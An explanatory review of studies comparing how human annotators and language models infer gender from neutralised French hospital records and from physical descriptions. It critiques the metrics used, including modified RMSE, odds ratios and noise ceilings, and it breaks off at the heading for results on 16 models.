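# How human annotators' gender stereotypes compare with those of language models in gender prediction tasks

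## What gender prediction tasks measure

In a gender prediction task, a person or a computer model guesses someone's gender from a text, a description or a list of facts. Researchers give the same items, each a single description, text or word, to people and to language models (the programs behind chatbots) and compare the guesses. The interesting items contain no pronoun, name or gendered word, so whatever sways the guess has to come from what the guesser already associates with women and men.

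One such item, from a study of French hospital records, describes a married patient who works as a salesperson in a market (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*). The answer is a number from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 meaning uncertain. A reader who thinks of the women who run the local cheese stalls may pick 3, while another who remembers men selling fish may pick 5. Both have read the item correctly, but their answers differ because they have met different market sellers.

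Statistics can't show which guess is right, because the share of women depends on which workers are counted. Women made up 40.7% of self-employed people in French retail outside shops (stalls, markets and distance selling) at the end of 2022, according to *Commerce et artisanat commercial* (2025), from the national statistics institute, Insee. They made up 71% of sales staff in one French region in 2020, according to Via Compétences' *Vendeurs*. The gap is wider between the broad classes in Insee's *Caractéristiques des emplois* (2022), where women made up 75.1% of "employés" (lower-level employees) and 30.3% of artisans, merchants and business heads. Readers can't tell from the item whether the patient owns the stall, so even someone who knew all these figures could defend either guess.

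In French, an item's wording would normally reveal the person's gender, since a male seller is a *vendeur* and a female one a *vendeuse*. Researchers therefore neutralise their items by removing the words and grammatical forms that reveal gender. Ngo and colleagues wrote occupations in both forms, as in "infirmier/infirmière" for a nurse, and replaced sentences with short factual entries. For example, they changed a note that a man "lives with his wife" to "living with others: yes" and "married: yes".

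### How a language model arrives at a guess

In its first stage of training, a language model receives an enormous amount of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher probability. If "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, the model makes fewer errors by favouring "she", so it learns to do so without anyone telling it that nurses are often women. The result is an association, which is a measured tendency for a cue to go with a guess of one gender. It reflects the text, which may over- or under-represent the women and men who actually do a job.

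A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives and is not very good at answering questions. Developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, and often on people's ratings of its replies. This further training produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use and the only kind in the hospital study.

This second stage may shift the guesses too. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten tuned models for stories about a main character in each of 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation and model. Typically, the main character was a woman in 65% to more than 80% of the stories. GPT-2 XL, which was released before such tuning was common, made the main character a man in 82.0% of its stories. Yet when the occupations were ranked from most female to most male, all ten tuned models matched human ratings of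 how male or female each job seems more closely than they matched US labour statistics. A model can therefore write about a much higher share of women than the workforce contains and still rank jobs in a stereotyped order.

It is hard to tell how much of the shift comes from tuning, because GPT-2 XL is also much smaller than the newer models and was trained on different text. The human ratings are another weakness, because they date from 2003 while the labour figures date from 2023.

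Tuning also seems to affect abstention, which means declining to guess or choosing "uncertain" or "neither". In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested 16 models and found that they abstained disproportionately on questions about non-binary people, especially the instruction-tuned and proprietary models.

### Reported gender, perceived gender, stereotypes and base rates

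A patient's reported gender is the one the patient gives or, in practice, the one in the hospital's file. Perceived gender is the one readers attribute to the patient, and it can differ from reader to reader. Readers also disagree about how feminine or masculine a writing style seems. In *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025) collected ten ratings for each of 510 English texts on a scale from very feminine to very masculine. Agreement was 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With agreement that low, a single label for each text leaves out most of what the readers said.

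A stereotype is a widely shared belief that links a social group to a trait, job or behaviour, whether or not the link is accurate. A base rate is the real proportion of women or men in a group, such as an occupation. People easily confuse the two, partly because the standard way to measure an occupational stereotype is to ask for a proportion. In *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*, Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) asked students, in seven languages, to estimate the shares of women and men in roughly 400 roles, and told them to describe the world as it is rather than as it should be. Ratings varied little between languages. Average ratings in French and English, for example, correlated at 0.93.

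These beliefs turn out to be fairly good. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared the English estimates with real British figures, mostly from official statistics. For the 205 roles with usable figures the correlation was 0.849. A high correlation still leaves room for error in the numbers themselves, and in a follow-up, Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016), in *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, published the line that best fits the data:

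estimated share of women = 0.242 + 0.479 × real share of women

For a job in which 90% of workers are women, the line predicts that people will estimate about 67%. People mostly know whether an occupation has more women or more men, but they underestimate the size of the imbalance.

American data look similar. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) asked 96 people to estimate the gender shares of 30 occupations each, from a set of 60. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the real shares. For individual estimates, the correlation was 0.64 after adjusting for participants' own gender and education. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from averaging, which matters for a study with only a few annotators (the people who label or rate its items).

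A correct belief about proportions may not be a stereotype. *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios* distinguishes beliefs about who tends to hold a job from the wider set of gendered beliefs that the job may call up. Someone can think that most nurses are women without thinking that women are naturally caring. Gygax and colleagues add that accurate beliefs can still be harmful. If people widely believe that women are worse at mathematics, girls may avoid mathematical careers, and the resulting shortage of women then makes it accurate to expect mathematicians to be men.

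### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

An annotator can answer "probably female" for a nurse without endorsing the view that nursing suits women. The classic evidence that knowing a stereotype differs from endorsing it concerns race. In the first study in *Stereotypes and Prejudice* (Devine, 1989), 40 white American students listed the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. They then filled in a questionnaire about their own racial attitudes, and Devine split them at the median into a high-prejudice and a low-prejudice group. The lists did not differ reliably between the groups, and two judges who read them could not tell which group a student belonged to.

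With about 20 students per group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. "Athletic" appeared on 75% of the high-prejudice lists and 50% of the low-prejudice ones, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The study does show well enough that people who reject a stereotype can still list its contents.

Gender stereotypes also affect people who don't intend to use them. Gygax and colleagues describe an earlier reading experiment in which people read "The nurses were walking through the station" and then a sentence that mentioned "several of the men". They had trouble with the second sentence, but not when the first sentence was about musicians. The readers had already pictured the nurses as women, even though the word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender.

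The wording of a question determines what a study measures. Wan and colleagues asked how likely it is for "someone to say" that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a certain physical attribute. They chose this phrase to measure associations that are common in the culture, without asking participants to endorse them. The hospital study asks directly for the patient's gender, so its answers reflect a mix of the associations annotators know, the gender proportions they believe are accurate and their willingness to commit to a guess.

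The answer "uncertain" is therefore ambiguous, because it can come from someone who has no association with the item or from someone who has one and holds it back. Devine discusses a 1981 experiment by Higgins and King in which people described themselves and others in line with traditional gender stereotypes when gender was not on their minds, and less traditionally when it was. A gender prediction task makes everyone think about gender, so an annotator who answers 4 on every item might still hesitate when a nurse turns out to be a man. Similarly, a model that answers "uncertain" when asked directly may still write stories full of female nurses. We can't tell from a model's guesses whether it endorses anything.

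### Three standards for the same guess

Researchers judge a guess against one of three standards: a neutral answer, the facts, or other people's guesses. The hospital study uses a neutral answer. The item contains no gender cue, so the proper response is 4, and any other response may reflect a stereotype. The facts can be either the base rate for the group or the reported gender of the individual. A study that judges a model by how people answer is using a human baseline.

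Barbers show how far these can come apart. The participants whose estimates Garnham and colleagues used overstated the share of men among barbers by more than 50 percentage points, which means that women were in fact the majority in the British figures. (That figure deserves some suspicion, since the official category may take in hairdressers too.) Taking it at face value, this is how three possible guesses about a barber fare:

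| Guess | Neutral answer as standard | British figures as standard | People's estimates as standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, probably female | Biased towards women | Right direction | Out of line |
| 4, uncertain | Correct | Misses the female majority | Out of line |
| 6, probably male | Biased towards men | Wrong direction | In line |

No guess passes all three tests. A model that answers 6 is biased, mistaken and perfectly human, depending on the column.

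People's estimates of an occupation's gender split usually favour the same gender as the real proportions. For example, women made up 87.3% of registered nurses in US labour statistics for 2025, as reproduced in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a study of AI-generated images. Guessing "female" for a registered nurse therefore matches both the base rate and what most people would say. It conflicts only with the neutral standard, although it is still wrong for about one nurse in eight.

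### Authors, subjects and the cost of a wrong guess

Guessing the gender of a text's author differs from guessing the gender of the person it describes. In the market seller example, the guess is about the person described, and the cues are facts about that person's life, written down by someone else. When the guess is about the author, the cues are topic, tone and word choice, and the text may be about anything. The type of task also limits what a guess can be compared with. Researchers can usually check a guess about an author or a patient against that person's reported gender. The phrases that Wan and colleagues used, such as "a defined jawline", describe nobody in particular, so there is no individual's gender to compare the guess with.

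In language technology, author profiling means inferring a writer's characteristics from their writing. Chen, Falk and colleagues review earlier studies in which readers linked sports terms to men and emotional terms to women, and more often misjudged the gender of male authors whose texts had features stereotypical of women. A program that relies on the same cues will misgender the people who least fit these stereotypes, and it treats the stereotypes as the way women and men ought to write.

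Such guesses can also affect personalisation, because a chatbot may adjust its replies to what it infers about the user. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how models link names with occupations. It found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave "engineer" in 95.2% of its occupation responses for men when the prompts conveyed gender only through a name. Such a model might often suggest engineering to a user with a male name who asks for career advice.

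In medicine, a wrong guess about a patient's gender can lead to a wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable treatment. Ngo and colleagues show a case in which the input listed the patient as male and the model still suggested menstrual problems as a possible diagnosis. This error is worse than a wrong guess because the model contradicted information it had been given, but a single example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

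## Guessing a patient's gender from social circumstances

In the hospital study, language models and people guessed patients' gender from short lists of facts about their lives. Ngo and colleagues gave 958 of these lists to nine models and asked nine people at a French university to rate 100 of them. The facts are social determinants of health, meaning the conditions in which people live and work, along with habits such as smoking. The design is simple, and most of the difficulties come from how the authors scored and compared the answers.

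### From a doctor's note to a neutral item

The notes come from Nantes University Hospital. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collection was built. The team started from 1.1 million notes about adult patients, found 32,666 reports with a "social history" section and drew 1,700 of those sections at random. A physician, a language technology researcher and an epidemiologist then marked every mention of 13 kinds of fact, such as marital status, occupation and tobacco use. This takes some judgement, and when two of them marked the same 200 sections, their agreement was 0.725, where 1 would mean identical labels. Some items therefore probably contain a wrong or missing fact.

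Ngo and colleagues kept the 958 sections that gave an occupation and at least three kinds of fact. Men made up 52% of these patients and women 48%. The authors then neutralised each section. This is what happened to one of them, in translation:

| Doctor's note | Neutralised item |
|---|---|
| Married, lives with his wife in a house with an upper floor | Living with others: yes; married: yes; housing: yes |
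| No home help, independent | (nothing) |
| A daughter of 57, and a son of 53 in the south-east | Descendants: yes |
| Retired, former factory director | Retired: yes; last occupation: "Directeur d'usine/Directrice d'usine" |
| No excessive drinking, according to his wife | Alcohol, none: yes |
| Apparently uses a walking frame | (nothing) |

The original French note reveals the patient's gender at least five times. The words for "married", "retired" and "former director" are masculine, and the note mentions a wife twice. The item omits the wife and gives the occupation in both masculine and feminine forms. Three French annotators chose these forms by discussing every occupation and consulting Insee's official list of job titles.

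The procedure also removes facts unrelated to grammar. A patient with a 57-year-old daughter is probably around 80, and factory directors of that generation were mostly men. A reader of the item knows only that the patient is retired and has children. Ngo and colleagues accept this loss in order to remove gendered wording.

Writing occupations in both forms was a sound choice. *Neutral is not fair enough* (Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet, 2023) describes an experiment in which French speakers named possible prime ministers. They named nearly three times as many women when the question said "candidat/candidate" as when it said only "candidat", the masculine form. In their own experiments, Spinelli and colleagues found that nouns with a single form for both genders still produced some bias towards men, and that short double forms such as "un·e enfant" (a child) gave more balanced results.

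The labels in front of the facts are a problem, though, because "Marié", "Retraité" and "Veuf" (widower) are masculine forms, and the items use them even when the patient is a woman. French uses the masculine by default for mixed groups and people whose gender is unknown, but readers don't treat this "masculine generic" as neutral. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which French and German speakers took masculine plurals to mean men even for jobs usually associated with women.

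Language models may be as sensitive to such wording. Doyen and Todirascu tested six of them in French and found masculine generics in about 79% of responses when the prompts contained some, and in about 28% when they contained none. The study measured the models' wording, not their guesses about a patient, but its results make it plausible that a label such as "Retraité" nudges a guess towards male. The nouns "mariage", "retraite" and "veuvage" would have avoided the problem because they name a situation rather than a person.

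### The models and their instructions

The prompt, written in French, asks the model to act as a French doctor who must determine a patient's gender from social information. The model answers on the scale from 1 to 7, which shows both its guess and its confidence. On this scale, 2 means "probably female", 3 "possibly female", 5 "possibly male" and 6 "probably male".

Six of the models are general-purpose, with a smaller and a larger version from each of three families: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, and Mistral 7B v0.3 and Mistral Small 24B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The other three are medical adaptations. OpenBioLLM and Med42 are based on Llama 3 70B, and HuatuoGPT is based on Qwen2.5 72B.

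Ngo and colleagues preferred models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so that patient data stays in the hospital. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Because a model's answers are partly random, the researchers ran each model three times and averaged the results. Overall scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 0.01.

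### Modified RMSE and its faults

To summarise 958 answers in one number, Ngo and colleagues adapted the root mean square error (RMSE), a common measure of how far a set of numbers falls from a target. The target here is 4. If x is an answer, the score is:

modified RMSE = sign of mean(x − 4) × √mean((x − 4)²)

The first part gives a plus sign if the answers lean male on average and a minus sign if they lean female. The second part squares each answer's distance from 4, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives a value between 0 and 3. Squaring makes confident answers count for more, so a 7 adds nine times as much to the average as a 5.

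The paper says that the sign comes from the mean absolute error, but that can't be right, because a mean absolute error is never negative and every model would seem to lean male. The intended measure must be the ordinary mean error, the average of x − 4, which the formula above uses.

The score has a more serious fault, which a few made-up sets of ten answers bring out:

| Ten answers | Average of x − 4 | Modified RMSE |
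|---|---|---|
| Ten 6s | +2.0 | +2.00 |
| Five 7s, four 1s, one 4 | +0.3 | +2.85 |
| Four 7s, five 1s, one 4 | −0.3 | −2.85 |

Ten 6s mean "probably male" for every patient, so those answers clearly lean male. The answers in the middle row are split almost evenly between women and men, yet their score is much higher. Changing one of the 7s in that row to a 1 moves the score from +2.85 to −2.85, so the answer for a single patient can turn a strong "male bias" into an equally strong "female bias".

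The reason is that the squared score is the sum of two quantities:

mean((x − 4)²) = (mean(x) − 4)² + variance of x

Only the first term on the right measures a lean towards one gender, while the variance measures how much the answers differ. In the middle row, the lean contributes 0.09 to the total of 8.1 and the variance contributes 8.01. Reporting the average answer and the variance separately would have solved the problem without any drawback.

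The fault matters for this dataset in particular. A model that guessed the gender of all 958 patients correctly and with full confidence would answer 7 for the 52% who are men and 1 for the 48% who are women. Its score would be +3.00, the largest male bias the scale allows.

### Scores for nine models

Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65. Ngo and colleagues describe the smaller model as confidently and consistently biased towards male answers, and the larger one as more nuanced but still giving mostly male answers. The scores alone don't support that description, since a model that gives many confident answers in both directions can also score 2.25. The paper's chart of how often each model gave each answer is better evidence of whether a model favours one gender.

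The paper also reports that smaller models are generally more confident in their guesses than larger ones. The Llama pair fits this pattern, although its two models also come from different releases. The Qwen pair hardly fits it, since the 7B model scored 0.97 and the 72B model 0.96 on a subset of 100 notes. Both Qwen models mostly avoided gendered answers on that subset.

The two Mistral models differ from each other much more than the two models in each of the other families do. Ngo and colleagues suggest that vocabulary size may be the cause, because the older model has about 33,000 tokens and the newer one about 131,000. This is only a guess, since the two models also differ in size and training data.

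The medically adapted models had slightly higher scores. The comparison is loose for Med42 and OpenBioLLM, because they derive from Llama 3 and the study compares them with Llama 3.3, a later release. It is fairer for HuatuoGPT, because the study includes its base model, Qwen2.5 72B. These results don't suggest that medical training makes a model more neutral about patients.

#### Checking the neutralisation

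Did neutralisation remove what it was supposed to remove? Ngo and colleagues gave four of the models 100 notes in four formats: the full text, only the sentences with relevant facts, the extracted facts in their original wording, and the neutralised facts. These are the modified RMSE scores:

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
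| Relevant sentences | 2.54 | 2.48 | 2.35 | 1.89 |
| Extracted facts | 2.60 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.85 |
| Neutralised facts | 2.25 | 1.56 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Scores stay about level until the last row and then fall. The authors conclude that the models had been relying on gendered wording, which seems right. However, the first row does not measure bias, because a note that mentions the patient's wife or husband all but reveals the patient's gender. A model that reads such notes correctly answers 7 or 1, so it scores close to 3 even if it has no stereotypes. Llama 3.3 70B's 2.48 on full text is therefore largely what accurate reading would produce. The fall to 1.56 means that its answers became less extreme once the gendered wording was removed.

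Llama 3.1 8B's score hardly changed. Either the model draws strong conclusions from social facts or it tends to give extreme numbers whatever the item says, and the score would be the same in both cases. The check also can't rule out gender leaks in the neutralised items, since they still contain labels such as "Veuf" (French for "widower").

#### Telling models to ignore gender markers

Ngo and colleagues also asked a Llama model and a Qwen model to predict gender while ignoring linguistic gender markers. The Llama model refused to follow the instructions in about 80% of its responses, answered "uncertain" in another 15%, and answered "male" in 5%. The Qwen model answered "uncertain" every time. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen prompt could reduce the effect of stereotypes in models that follow instructions well.

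That reading is generous, because the instruction ruled out grammatical markers but not occupations or smoking habits. A model that followed it literally would have answered as it does on neutralised items, where both of the larger models still made some gendered guesses. The Qwen model answered "uncertain" every time, which is more than the instruction required. Perhaps any mention of gender markers makes a model less likely to guess gender on any basis. A hospital might be happy with that, but the associations could still reappear when the model summarises a patient's case.

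### Which facts go with which guesses

Because a single score can't show why a model guessed as it did, Ngo and colleagues tested whether each fact made a male or a female guess more likely. They compared male guesses (answers from 5 to 7) with all other answers, then did the same for female guesses (1 to 3). An "uncertain" answer therefore counts as "not male" in the first analysis and "not female" in the second, and a 5, the least confident male guess, counts as much as a 7.

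Take an invented example with 100 patients, 20 of them manual workers:

| | Male guess | Any other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Among manual workers, the odds of a male guess are 15 to 5, or 3. Among everyone else, they are 35 to 45, or about 0.78. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean manual work makes no difference to the guess, and a ratio below 1 would mean it makes a male guess less likely.

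Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large. It keeps the totals in the table fixed and assumes that the 50 male guesses are distributed at random among the 100 patients. Under that assumption, the probability that 15 or more of them fall on the 20 manual workers, called the p-value, is about 0.011. The test is one-tailed, so it checks only for an excess of male guesses among manual workers, not a shortage. Ngo and colleagues treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

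A significant result can still be very imprecise. In the example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.3 to 11.6, so manual work might matter a little or a great deal.

The analysis of the models used Insee's six broad occupational classes, plus a seventh group for homemakers. Most models linked manual workers with male guesses, with odds ratios from 1.36 to 17.64. Most also linked "employés", the class that covers office, sales and service staff, with female guesses, with odds ratios from 1.58 to 7.97. Farm workers were associated with male guesses and homemakers with female ones. Mistral 7B v0.3 was the exception, showing a different pattern.

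Among the other facts, retirement was associated with male guesses (ratios of 1.31 to 2.95), and so was tobacco and alcohol use (1.02 to 3.19), though a ratio of 1.02 is almost no association. Being married or in a relationship strongly influenced Qwen2.5 7B but not the other models, including the larger Qwen model. The two Qwen models were therefore influenced by different facts, even though they had almost the same score on the 100 notes.

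Outside the occupations, students had the largest ratios, at more than 5.84 for female guesses. These ratios are probably based on very few patients. The 1,700 sections contain only about 50 student labels, compared with roughly 440 for retirement, and requiring each note to give an occupation likely removed some of the students.

The occupational ratios look less strange next to the French workforce. According to Insee's *Une photographie du marché du travail en 2025*, 27.6% of working men and 6.9% of working women were manual workers that year. An odds ratio comes out the same whichever way round one reads the table, so these two percentages are enough to calculate it:

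(27.6 / 72.4) ÷ (6.9 / 93.1) ≈ 5.1

The "employés" class includes 37.5% of women and 11.7% of men, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 4.5 for women. Both figures fall within the range of the models' ratios, so some models exaggerated the real imbalance and others understated it. The comparison is rough because many of the patients had retired and had worked in a labour market that no longer exists.

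### Nine human annotators

The human part of the study was much smaller. Nine college-aged people of different genders and nationalities at a French university rated 100 of the items, half about men and half about women. Ngo and colleagues sorted the raters into two groups, five who relied on stereotypes to guess and four who favoured neutral answers.

Modified RMSE doesn't reproduce this split cleanly. Scores were generally lower in the neutral group, but annotator 3, who belongs to that group, was an exception. The way the score is calculated may explain why. Someone who answers 4 for 60 patients and uses only 1s and 7s for the other 40 scores about 1.9 in absolute terms, whereas someone who picks 3 or 5 every time scores only 1.0, despite having guessed a gender for every patient. Annotator 3 may not have answered this way, but the score clearly isn't a good measure of how often a person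 declines to guess.

The split also complicates the paper's proposal that medical models should be at least as neutral as people, because these nine people differed in how neutral they were.

On the same 100 items, annotators and models both linked manual workers with male guesses, and "employés" and homemakers with female ones. The annotators also linked artisans, merchants and business heads with men. The models' occupational associations were similar to the annotators' but slightly weaker. Med42's were stronger than Llama 3.3's and OpenBioLLM's were weaker, although the medical models as a group had slightly higher modified RMSE scores than the general ones. A model's ratings can evidently be further from 4 even when they depend less on occupation.

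Both people and models associated past smoking or drinking, retirement, and being single or widowed with men, and they associated living with others with women. The link between widowhood and men is surprising because women tend to outlive their husbands. Most widowed people are therefore women, and a guess based on experience should be female. The other associations look like ordinary stereotyping, or knowledge of who smokes and who does manual work.

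People and models may have agreed about widowed patients because both responded to the masculine label. The item says "Veuf: oui", which a French reader could easily take to mean "widower: yes". The labels can't explain every result, since the models linked students with women even though "Étudiant" is also masculine. But they could have strengthened the link between retirement and men, and the study didn't include versions of the items without them.

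The annotators' nationalities may matter as well. Burnel, Esnard and colleagues (2026), in *Data From the NeFeLaE Project*, asked 116 adults in France and 110 in Brazil how masculine or feminine people consider 56 occupations to be. Ratings in the two countries mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But on a converted scale from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine), cooks averaged 35 in France and 64 in Brazil, and pastry chefs averaged 41 and 72. In a group of nine, one or two people who grew up elsewhere could change the result for occupations like these.

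### Measuring the similarity

Ngo and colleagues conclude that people and models draw on shared social stereotypes. They based this on looking at heatmaps, grids with one row or column for each person or model and colours showing the strength of the evidence. They didn't calculate how similar the patterns were. They call the human part of the study a proof of concept, meant to show that the method works on people as well as on models, and they warn against broad claims about human stereotypes.

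The heatmaps are also hard to compare by eye because they leave out every odds ratio below 1. An empty cell may stand for 0.95, which is practically no association, or for 0.1, a very strong negative one. A person and a model could match in all the visible cells and still disagree badly in the empty ones. Showing male and female guesses separately helps a little, since a fact that discourages male guesses often encourages female ones, but it doesn't help when the fact makes people answer "uncertain".

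For the occupations alone, seven groups, nine models and two kinds of guess make 126 tests. With a threshold of 0.05, about six of them could come out significant even if no model associated any occupation with a gender. Chance could therefore explain the weaker associations, but it isn't a good explanation for manual workers, where most of the models agree and some of the ratios are very large. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine responded to the same items and any quirk in the items would affect them all.

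The human evidence comes mostly from five people. An annotator who nearly always answers 4 makes too few male or female guesses for a useful odds ratio, and one who always answers 4 has no odds ratio.

A better comparison would be easy to compute from the same data. For each fact, one would calculate the odds ratio of a male guess for the people and again for a model, keep the ratios below 1, take logarithms and correlate the two lists. Logarithms put positive and negative associations on an equal footing. In base 2, for instance, they count doublings, so that a ratio of 4 becomes 2 and a ratio of 0.25 becomes −2. With invented numbers for four facts:

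| Fact | People's odds ratio | Model's odds ratio | People, log₂ | Model, log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual worker | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Retired | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −2 |
| "Employé" | 0.25 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.91. Excluding the ratios below 1 would leave only two facts, and a correlation between two points is meaningless. Real data would have more facts and some cells that complicate the calculation. For example, if every homemaker in the sample received a female guess, the calculation would require dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell of the table first.

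The correlation would need a margin of error, which one could estimate by recalculating it on many random resamples of the patients and annotators. It would also need to be compared with the highest possible correlation, or noise ceiling, because disagreement among annotators limits how closely anything can match their average.

Even this comparison would treat each fact separately. Retired patients are more likely to be widowed, and manual workers may be more likely to have smoked, so a link between past smoking and male guesses could be a link between manual work and male guesses. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study combinations of facts. A regression on all the facts at once would partly separate their effects, and one could then correlate its coefficients for people and models in the same way. With 100 items and nine annotators, those coefficients would be imprecise.

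Burnel and colleagues published a larger set of human ratings for occupations in November 2026, eight months after the hospital study. Salespeople scored 56, close to neutral, while nurses scored 73 and directors 32. One could average a model's answers for each occupation that appears in both studies and see how closely the averages follow these ratings. The ratings also have drawbacks, because participants saw every job title in the masculine form and judged how society sees the job rather than guessing anyone's gender.

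## Correlating human and model ratings item by item

Ngo and colleagues compared people and models by looking at heatmaps. Wan and colleagues instead had people and language models rate the same 316 physical descriptions, such as "a defined waist", and calculated the correlation between each model's ratings and the people's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean no such relation. Whether a value in between counts as high depends on how much people disagree about these descriptions.

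### Three ratings for each description

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 produced 170 of the descriptions, and another 96 came from six popular novels, including *Twilight* and the first volume of *The Lord of the Rings*. The other 50 came from people who looked at portraits and named the features that made someone look like a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

The 304 participants, all in the United States, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone is to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature. Nobody rated the same description for two genders. This kept participants from comparing women and men directly, which might have led them to exaggerate or even out the difference. The drawback is that a description's ratings for women and for men come from different people, so the gap between them contains the noise of both groups. The paper reports an average of 17 ratings per description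 and gender, although 14,706 ratings over 948 combinations average about 15.5.

The question gives the gender and asks about the feature, so it is not quite the same as guessing gender. "Brown eyes" could get a high rating for everyone, so finding out whether a description is associated with one gender requires comparing its ratings across genders. This comparison showed that 53% of the descriptions were significantly more associated with one gender than with the others, far more than the about 5% expected by chance.

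These are the average ratings by source:

| Source of the descriptions | Woman | Man | Non-binary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 4.71 | 4.25 | 4.07 |
| Written by participants | 4.20 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Novels | 4.24 | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| All | 4.50 | 4.29 | 3.98 |

Overall, the descriptions seem to fit women best, but only because of the AI-generated ones, since men score slightly higher in the other two rows. Wan and colleagues mention that their collection may contain too many features that people see as feminine, and the table suggests that these features came from the two AI models.

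The correlation between ratings for women and ratings for men also depends on the source of the descriptions. For descriptions that participants wrote, it was −0.61, so a feature that suited women tended not to suit men, as one would expect when people are asked for signs of gender. For descriptions from novels, it was +0.27, probably because some features are common and others rare.

### How high a correlation can go

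Wan and colleagues calculate two reference values from the human ratings. Both start from a simple model of how a rating comes about:

rating = true value of the description + the rater's noise

The true value is the average that would emerge if the whole population rated the description. The noise is whatever makes one rater differ from that average, and it is zero on average. Call the variance of the true values V and the variance of the noise N. Averaging k raters divides the noise variance by k, so the share of the variance in the averages that reflects real differences between descriptions is:

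ICC(1,k) = V / (V + N/k)

ICC stands for intraclass correlation. Now imagine a perfect predictor that always gives the true value. Its covariance with the human average is V, because the noise is unrelated to the true values. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives:

V / (√V × √(V + N/k)) = √ICC(1,k)

This is the noise ceiling, which a model can exceed by chance in a small sample but not by being better at the task.

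The leave-one-rater-out correlation measures how well an ordinary person does. One takes a single rater, correlates that person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and repeats this for every rater. The covariance is again V, but this time there is noise on both sides:

V / √((V + N) × (V + N/(k − 1)))

Wan and colleagues call both values ceilings. The name suits only the first, because a model can easily beat a typical rater.

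Suppose V is 1, N is 3 and each description has 17 raters. ICC(1,17) is then 1 / (1 + 3/17), or 0.85, and the ceiling is its square root, about 0.92. A typical single rater reaches 1 / √(4 × 1.1875), about 0.46.

A model with a correlation of 0.6 therefore does better than a typical person, but that is a low standard because one person's ratings are mostly noise. Dividing 0.6 by 0.92 gives 0.65, an estimate of the model's correlation with the true values, and squaring that gives 0.42. So the model accounts for about 42% of the real variation in how people collectively see the descriptions.

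Comparing the model with the average of several people is more informative. With the same numbers, the average of two new raters would correlate with the 17-person average at 0.58, and the average of three at 0.65. The model's correlation falls between these two values. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how models represent word meaning, makes this kind of comparison on real ratings, and more studies should do the same.

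A single rater's scores can differ greatly from a large group's average. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same samples of second-language speech. Their average was almost free of noise, with a ceiling of 0.99, but individual raters' scores correlated with it at only 0.57 to 0.62.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings, says that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough. Its formula uses a target reliability of 0.8. In the example above, 12 raters would reach that target, and nine, the number in the hospital study, would give a reliability of 0.75.

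#### When raters disagree more about some items

The ICC formula assumes equal noise for every item and the same number of ratings for each. Gender ratings probably break the first assumption, since people are likely to agree more about "a thick beard" than about "a narrow nose". Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a version that needs neither assumption. For each item, one divides the variance among its raters by the number of raters. The average of these values is the noise, and subtracting it from the variance of the item averages leaves the real variance:

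ceiling² = (variance of the item averages − average noise) / variance of the item averages

For a set of film ratings in which some films had 5 ratings and others had hundreds, a standard ICC gave a reliability of 0.90. When Cumlin split the raters into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at only 0.73, close to the new formula's estimate of 0.72.

That check works because the squared ceiling estimates the correlation between two independent panels of similar raters. In the earlier example, ratings from a second group of 17 people would correlate with the first group's at about 0.85. A model with a correlation of 0.9 would follow the published ratings more closely than a repeat of the study would.

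### Results for 16 models

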